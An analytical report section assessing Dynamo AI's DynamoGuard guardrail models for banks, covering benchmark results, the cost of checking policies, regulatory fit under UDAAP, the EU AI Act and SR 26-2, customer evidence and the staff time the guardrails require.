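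Run-time policy models look weaker in an outside test. For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 policies for 1,000 conversations and asked models to list every rule that a conversation violated. Policies at the easiest level averaged 16 independent rules, while those at the hardest averaged 33 interdependent rules that used invented terminology. The score, out of 100, gives credit for lists that match the correct one exactly or nearly.

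The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 23.6 when it read a whole policy at once and 52.4 when it judged one rule at a time. GPT-5.5, a much stronger general model, scored about the same both ways (54.2 and 55.5). DynaGuard can't list the violated rules, so it judged one rule at a time and scored 6.5. Even on the easiest policies it scored 17.1, which casts doubt on how well its results carry over to other people's policies. Identifying the violated rules is much harder than DynamoGuard's task of giving one label under one policy, and a guardrail that names the wrong rule may still block the right message.

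### The cost of reading the policy every time

Dynamo AI's main argument against putting policies in a prompt is cost. *Breaking the Bank on AI Guardrails?* (Fozdar, 2025) estimates that a well-defined policy takes about 250 tokens (the pieces of words that model providers charge for), so twelve policies add 3,000 tokens to each request. Over 100 million requests, that comes to 300 billion tokens, or $750,000 at GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million.

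The arithmetic is right, but the total depends heavily on how a company arranges the checks. The next table uses Fozdar's price and a 400-token message, the length in another of Fozdar's comparisons, and counts only input tokens. The last row assumes a 90% discount from prompt caching, in which a provider charges less for text that repeats at the start of each request. Actual discounts vary.

| Way of checking 12 policies | Input tokens per request | Cost of 100 million requests |
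|---|---|---|
| Policies added to the main model's prompt | 3,000 extra | $750,000 |
| Twelve separate calls to a checking model | 7,800 | $1,950,000 |
| One separate call for all twelve | 3,400 | $850,000 |
| One separate call, policies cached | 3,400 | $175,000 |

Caching works well here because every request contains the same policies. A model that costs a tenth as much per token would cut every figure in the table to a tenth. But checking all twelve policies in one call can reduce accuracy, as it did for gpt-oss-safeguard in SafePyramid, and the cheapest models may lose the most accuracy.

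In more recent tests, Majumdar and colleagues paid between $17 and $63 to run GPT-5.6 over 4,000 Bluesky posts, and the cost rose as they included more of the policy. At the highest rate, 100 million posts would cost about $1.6 million, so a leading model with a long policy is still expensive, although many of the posts tested included images. A longer policy had much less effect on Gemma 4, an open model they ran on their own hardware. It slowed from 61 posts a minute to 49 when the policy text grew from 242 words to 3,014. A company that runs its own model would therefore overestimate the slowdown from a long policy if it only counted tokens.

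Fozdar also writes that six guardrails with Llama Guard would need six GPUs. Six separate copies would, but one copy can check several categories in a single call. Dynamo AI's own researchers prompted it to list all the violated categories. Pioneer's *GLiGuard* describes another small model, which handles four moderation tasks in one pass, with no added delay for further checks, according to its developer.

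DynamoGuard's computing costs depend on whether it checks the user's input or the model's output. At five requests a second, the rate in Fozdar's comparison, 100 million requests take about 231 days. Renting one GPU for that long would cost about $17,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. One 40-gigabyte GPU has room for twelve input guardrails, which would keep it busy less than half the time if each took the fast classifier's 0.0074 seconds per request. The $17,000 is far less than the cost in any row of the table.

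Twelve output guardrails, at two per GPU, would need six GPUs. These would cost about $100,000, which is much closer to the cost of a cached prompt. Dynamo AI's fee and staff time would be extra. Dynamo AI estimates that evaluating five guardrails takes 15 to 40 hours of work, and a bank should repeat at least part of that work whenever a policy changes, whether it makes the change by retraining a model or editing a prompt.

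## Use in banks and other regulated companies

A bank is generally responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. *Why Should Financial Services Guardrail their GenAI Systems?* (Fozdar, 2024) reports that some policymakers and a US Supreme Court justice have said a company could be held liable for its AI's statements. It also quotes Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who said that protecting investors requires the people who deploy a model to put guardrails in place. Gensler asked whether they had tested those guardrails and updated them for new regulations.

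Lawsuits are a growing worry too. US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by Gallagher Re and MIT cited in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022, so the 2021 count was presumably tiny and the percentage sounds more alarming than it is.

### Turning a legal duty into guardrails

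In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP) in consumer finance. Roughly, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. It is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is abusive if it interferes with their understanding of a product or takes unreasonable advantage of them. A chatbot's misleading answer can be deceptive in the same way as a misleading leaflet.

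*Guardrails for UDAAP* (Ross, 2024) says that financial companies often ask Dynamo AI which controls would reduce this risk, and it proposes four groups of guardrails. The last column below adds what each group would need, besides the message itself, to work properly.

| Group | Examples from Ross | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear language | No slang; no promises the bank hasn't approved | A list of approved promises |
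| Product transparency | No pressure to buy; all critical details included | The product's current terms |
| Discrimination | No discriminatory language; no discussion of protected classes, such as race or sex | Answers given to other customers |
| Sensitive topics | Complaints go to a person; no sending the same FAQ page repeatedly | The earlier conversation, and staff to take over |

A guardrail is best at catching a sentence that is wrong from its wording alone. If a chatbot writes "You're guaranteed to get this loan", an output guardrail can detect the unapproved promise and block it.

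A true sentence can also mislead. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that an account has "no monthly fee," but the bank waives the fee only for balances above $1,500, and the customer said ten messages earlier that she has $300. A guardrail that checks only the latest question and answer lacks the information to flag this. It might catch the problem if it also had the account's terms and the earlier messages, but the bank's application would have to supply them.

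Unequal treatment is harder to detect because it may not show up in any single conversation. A chatbot might tell customers in one neighborhood how to get a fee refunded and tell customers in another only that the fee is correct, and every answer could still be polite and accurate. The bank would have to compare answers across many customers, or send the chatbot the same question with only the address changed.

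Ross's proposed ban on discussing protected classes could even make service less equal. A widow who asks how to take her late husband's name off an account has mentioned her marital status, which US lending law protects. If the guardrail blocks her question, she gets worse service than a customer who reports a lost card.

False alarms can be a legal problem as well as an annoyance. Ross lists failure to get timely factual answers among the UDAAP risks, and mentions "doom loops" in which customers could not reach a person. A guardrail that wrongly blocks an urgent question could cause this kind of harm, and the risk rises with more guardrails because their false alarms add up. Referring the customer to a member of staff is much safer than only blocking the message.

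Ross says guardrails are one part of a wider strategy and that each use of AI should go through a risk assessment. Dynamo AI makes the same point in its Playbook, but tells financial firms on its current sales page that "pre-approved policy replaces case-by-case legal review". A bank can reuse a policy on promises or slang, but the $1,500 condition applies to one account, and someone who knows the law would still need to check how the chatbot describes it.

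### Customers and investors

The best public evidence that a regulated company uses DynamoGuard is a February 2025 announcement about Experian, the credit-reporting company. According to Dynamo AI (2025), Experian had used Dynamo AI's products in production for about 12 months in North America, the EU and the UK. The uses included customer support and call center chatbots. Connie Cheung, a vice president at Experian, endorsed the products by name, which makes it credible that Experian used them.

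The announcement is much weaker evidence that the guardrails work well. Cheung gave no results. Dynamo AI reported that its software analyzes typical prompts in under 20 milliseconds, without specifying the hardware or the number of guardrails. It also reported "notably low false positive rates" and high recall, but gave no figure for either. Crowdfund Insider's *Dynamo AI Helps Accelerate Experian’s GenAI Adoption* (2025) draws on the same announcement, so it isn't a second source.

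The largest usage figure comes from co-founder Christian Lau's testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on September 18, 2025. According to Dynamo AI's (2025) summary of the testimony, its guardrails check over a million user interactions a day for security problems and breaches of bank policies. The figure deserves more trust than one in an advertisement because knowingly giving the committee false information is a crime, as stated on the disclosure form Lau (2025) filed for the hearing. It is also easy to believe, since it averages only about 12 interactions a second.

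The figure measures volume and doesn't show how accurate the guardrails are. Dynamo AI doesn't name a bank in its summary or say whether an interaction that passes through five guardrails counts once or five times. At the 1.5% false positive rate that Fozdar reported after two rounds of corrections, a million harmless interactions a day would produce 15,000 false alarms, though the actual number is unknown.

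Lau also told Congress that for nearly every AI project that succeeds at a financial institution, another never reaches production because the institution can't manage the risk. This may well be true, but it also gives institutions a reason to buy Dynamo AI's products. One of Lau's recommendations was that Congress support independent companies that provide evaluations and guardrails, and Dynamo AI is such a company.

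The evidence from Japan is weaker. In April 2025, Dynamo AI (2025) announced that Itochu Techno-Solutions, an IT services company, had chosen its software after the two companies worked on a chatbot that answers questions about financial guidelines. The guardrails enforced custom policies in Japanese, which many small models handle less well than English. But Itochu was still preparing the chatbot for production, and Dynamo AI published no measured results. Itochu also planned to show the product to its own customers in finance, so it was a sales partner as well as a user.

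None of these sources names a bank that uses DynamoGuard, and neither does Dynamo AI's current page for financial firms. Banks may not want attackers to know which controls they use. But H2O.ai, which sells tools for testing models, said it had worked with staff at Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and Fifth Third, according to American Banker's *The tech companies building AI guardrails for banks*.

Dynamo AI has a financial link to banks through Canapi Ventures, a venture capital firm backed by banks. Canapi and Nexus Venture Partners invested in Dynamo AI's $15.1 million Series A funding round. A Canapi partner told WilmingtonBiz (2024) that the firm invests in cybersecurity partly because of its investors and its focus on banks. In its announcement of the round, DynamoFL said that Canapi connects the companies it funds to a network of banks, and that a subsidiary of the bank holding company Live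 Oak Bancshares advises Canapi.

These connections could help Dynamo AI find customers, but a bank with money in Canapi would have some financial interest in recommending the product. Canapi also led a funding round for Ethos, which sells banks software for managing model risk.

### The EU's banned practices

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI. The first bans took effect on February 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Shortly before that date, Dynamo AI launched five ready-made guardrails for Article 5 as part of its Foundation Guardrails. These five guardrails cover only text-based systems.

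- **Manipulation or deceptive language** has an output guardrail.
- **Social scoring**, which rates people by their behavior or personal traits, has input and output guardrails.
- **Assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime** has input and output guardrails.
- **Inferring or categorizing people's traits from biometric data** has input and output guardrails.
- **Emotion recognition** has an output guardrail.

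Such a guardrail could block an employee's request for a chatbot to rank customers by their social behavior. But most of the practices banned by Article 5 don't require a chatbot. A bank might run a social scoring program on its customer database overnight, or install software that infers call center workers' emotions from their voices. No prompt or response would pass through DynamoGuard in either case. To comply, the bank has to find out what its AI systems do and shut down the prohibited ones.

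The EU AI Act has changed since Dynamo AI released these guardrails. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. This gives banks more time, because the high-risk list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness.

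The amendment did not postpone the existing Article 5 bans, and it added two more. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the new bans take effect on December 2, 2026. One covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Dynamo AI's five guardrails from early 2025 predate both bans.

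Filters may matter more under the new bans than under the old ones. The prohibition depends partly on whether a provider has taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures", and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the law's recitals discuss input and output classifiers among the possible safeguards. An input guardrail for text could check the prompts people send to an image generator but not the images it produces, so the provider would need other safeguards.

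### US guidance on model risk

From 2011, US banks managed the risks of their models under a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say they won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

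SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but keeps other AI models in scope. A bank's chatbot is therefore outside the guidance, though the agencies still expect the bank to decide on appropriate controls for it.

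The agencies do not mention guardrail models, and their definition doesn't make clear whether SR 26-2 covers them. DynamoGuard's guardrails are small language models, according to Dynamo AI's *AI Guardrails Overview*, and language models usually generate text. But a guardrail that only turns a message into a score looks more like a traditional classifier, which SR 26-2 covers. On this reading, the guidance would probably cover the fast classifier in Lin's 2024 comparison. The full model writes out its reasons, so it could count as generative AI and be excluded. A simple keyword filter would also be excluded, because the definition leaves out deterministic rules.

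So a bank could end up applying the guidance to the guardrail and not to the chatbot it checks. This would be an odd result, but a cautious bank might reasonably treat all its guardrail models as covered. The recommended practices make sense for them anyway, and several would be demanding for a DynamoGuard customer:

- A bank should understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, even if parts of it are proprietary. Dynamo AI has not disclosed its base models or explained how its data generation technique works.
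- A bank that customizes a vendor model should document, justify and evaluate the changes. Every custom content policy is a change of this kind.
- Experts independent enough to be objective should challenge the model. In DynamoGuard's first round of labels, the person who wrote the policy also judges the examples.
- A bank should assess risks that several models share. A dozen guardrails trained on data from one language model may all miss the same kind of message.

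The agencies also say that models used to meet regulatory requirements generally carry more risk than others. A guardrail that blocks misleading statements to customers has that purpose, so a bank would have trouble dismissing it as a minor tool.

Dynamo AI says every decision comes with a record of the policy version, the clause violated and the action taken. An auditor would find that useful, but the record shows only what the guardrail decided. A bank still needs human labels on a sample of messages to know how often the guardrail was right.

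The gap in guidance on generative AI may not last. The agencies plan to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since published a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). It covers banks' use of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", in customer service and other work, and has sections on extending model risk management, on vendors, and on testing and monitoring. Examiners may therefore ask about a chatbot and its guardrails even though SR 26-2 does not cover the chatbot.

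Dynamo AI has also tried to influence international practice by responding to a Financial Stability Board consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. The Board coordinates financial regulators across major economies. Dynamo AI's *Response to Consultation* mostly agreed with the draft but suggested several additions, including guidance on how internal governance can prepare for future risks. Two of its requests, for consistent controls across all of a company's generative AI and for the independence of technical controls, concern the kind of product Dynamo AI sells.

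Both requests are sensible, and both would benefit a company that sells one set of controls for every model. A filter from another vendor is a useful second check on a model provider's own safety training, but it is only partly independent if the customer uses that provider's model to write the filter's training data. The response contains no data on how well any control works.

### Staff time

Dynamo AI's promise of custom guardrails "in minutes" leaves out most of the staff time. The table shows the Playbook's estimates for a set of five guardrails.

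| Task | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, over four weeks | A product or technology employee oversees the process | 40 |
| | Risk, legal or security experts design or validate the policies | 10 |
| | Technical staff answer questions | 8–16 |
| | **Total** | **58–66** |
| Evaluation, over four weeks | Staff build test sets, measure errors and make improvements | 15–40 |
| Monitoring, every week | Staff handle incidents and reports | 3–5 |
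| | Technical staff watch for declining performance and make improvements | 2–4 |
| | **Total** | **5–9** |

Creation and evaluation together take 73 to 106 hours if none of the work overlaps. Monitoring takes 260 to 468 hours a year, or roughly an eighth to a quarter of a full-time job. Some companies also spend one to four weeks connecting the guardrails to their existing reporting systems. These are estimates for a typical case, and a bank with strict approval procedures could easily need more time.

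Dynamo AI recommends that staff audit a sample of messages at least once a day and that software monitor continuously for unusual activity. Its examples of warning signs include a 20% rise in violations per hour and a user who sends more than 50 prompts in a minute. In a critical case, the bank may have to block a user or switch off the whole system. Someone then has to find the cause and correct the policy or the model.

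Even if staff spent all five weekly hours of incident monitoring reading messages, at one a minute, they would read only about 15,600 a year. If 1% of messages break a policy and the guardrails catch 95% of those, one message in 2,000 is a missed violation, and a random sample of 15,600 would contain about eight. A bank could hardly estimate recall from eight cases spread across five guardrails, so it would need many more hours of review or a separate test set with plenty of known violations.
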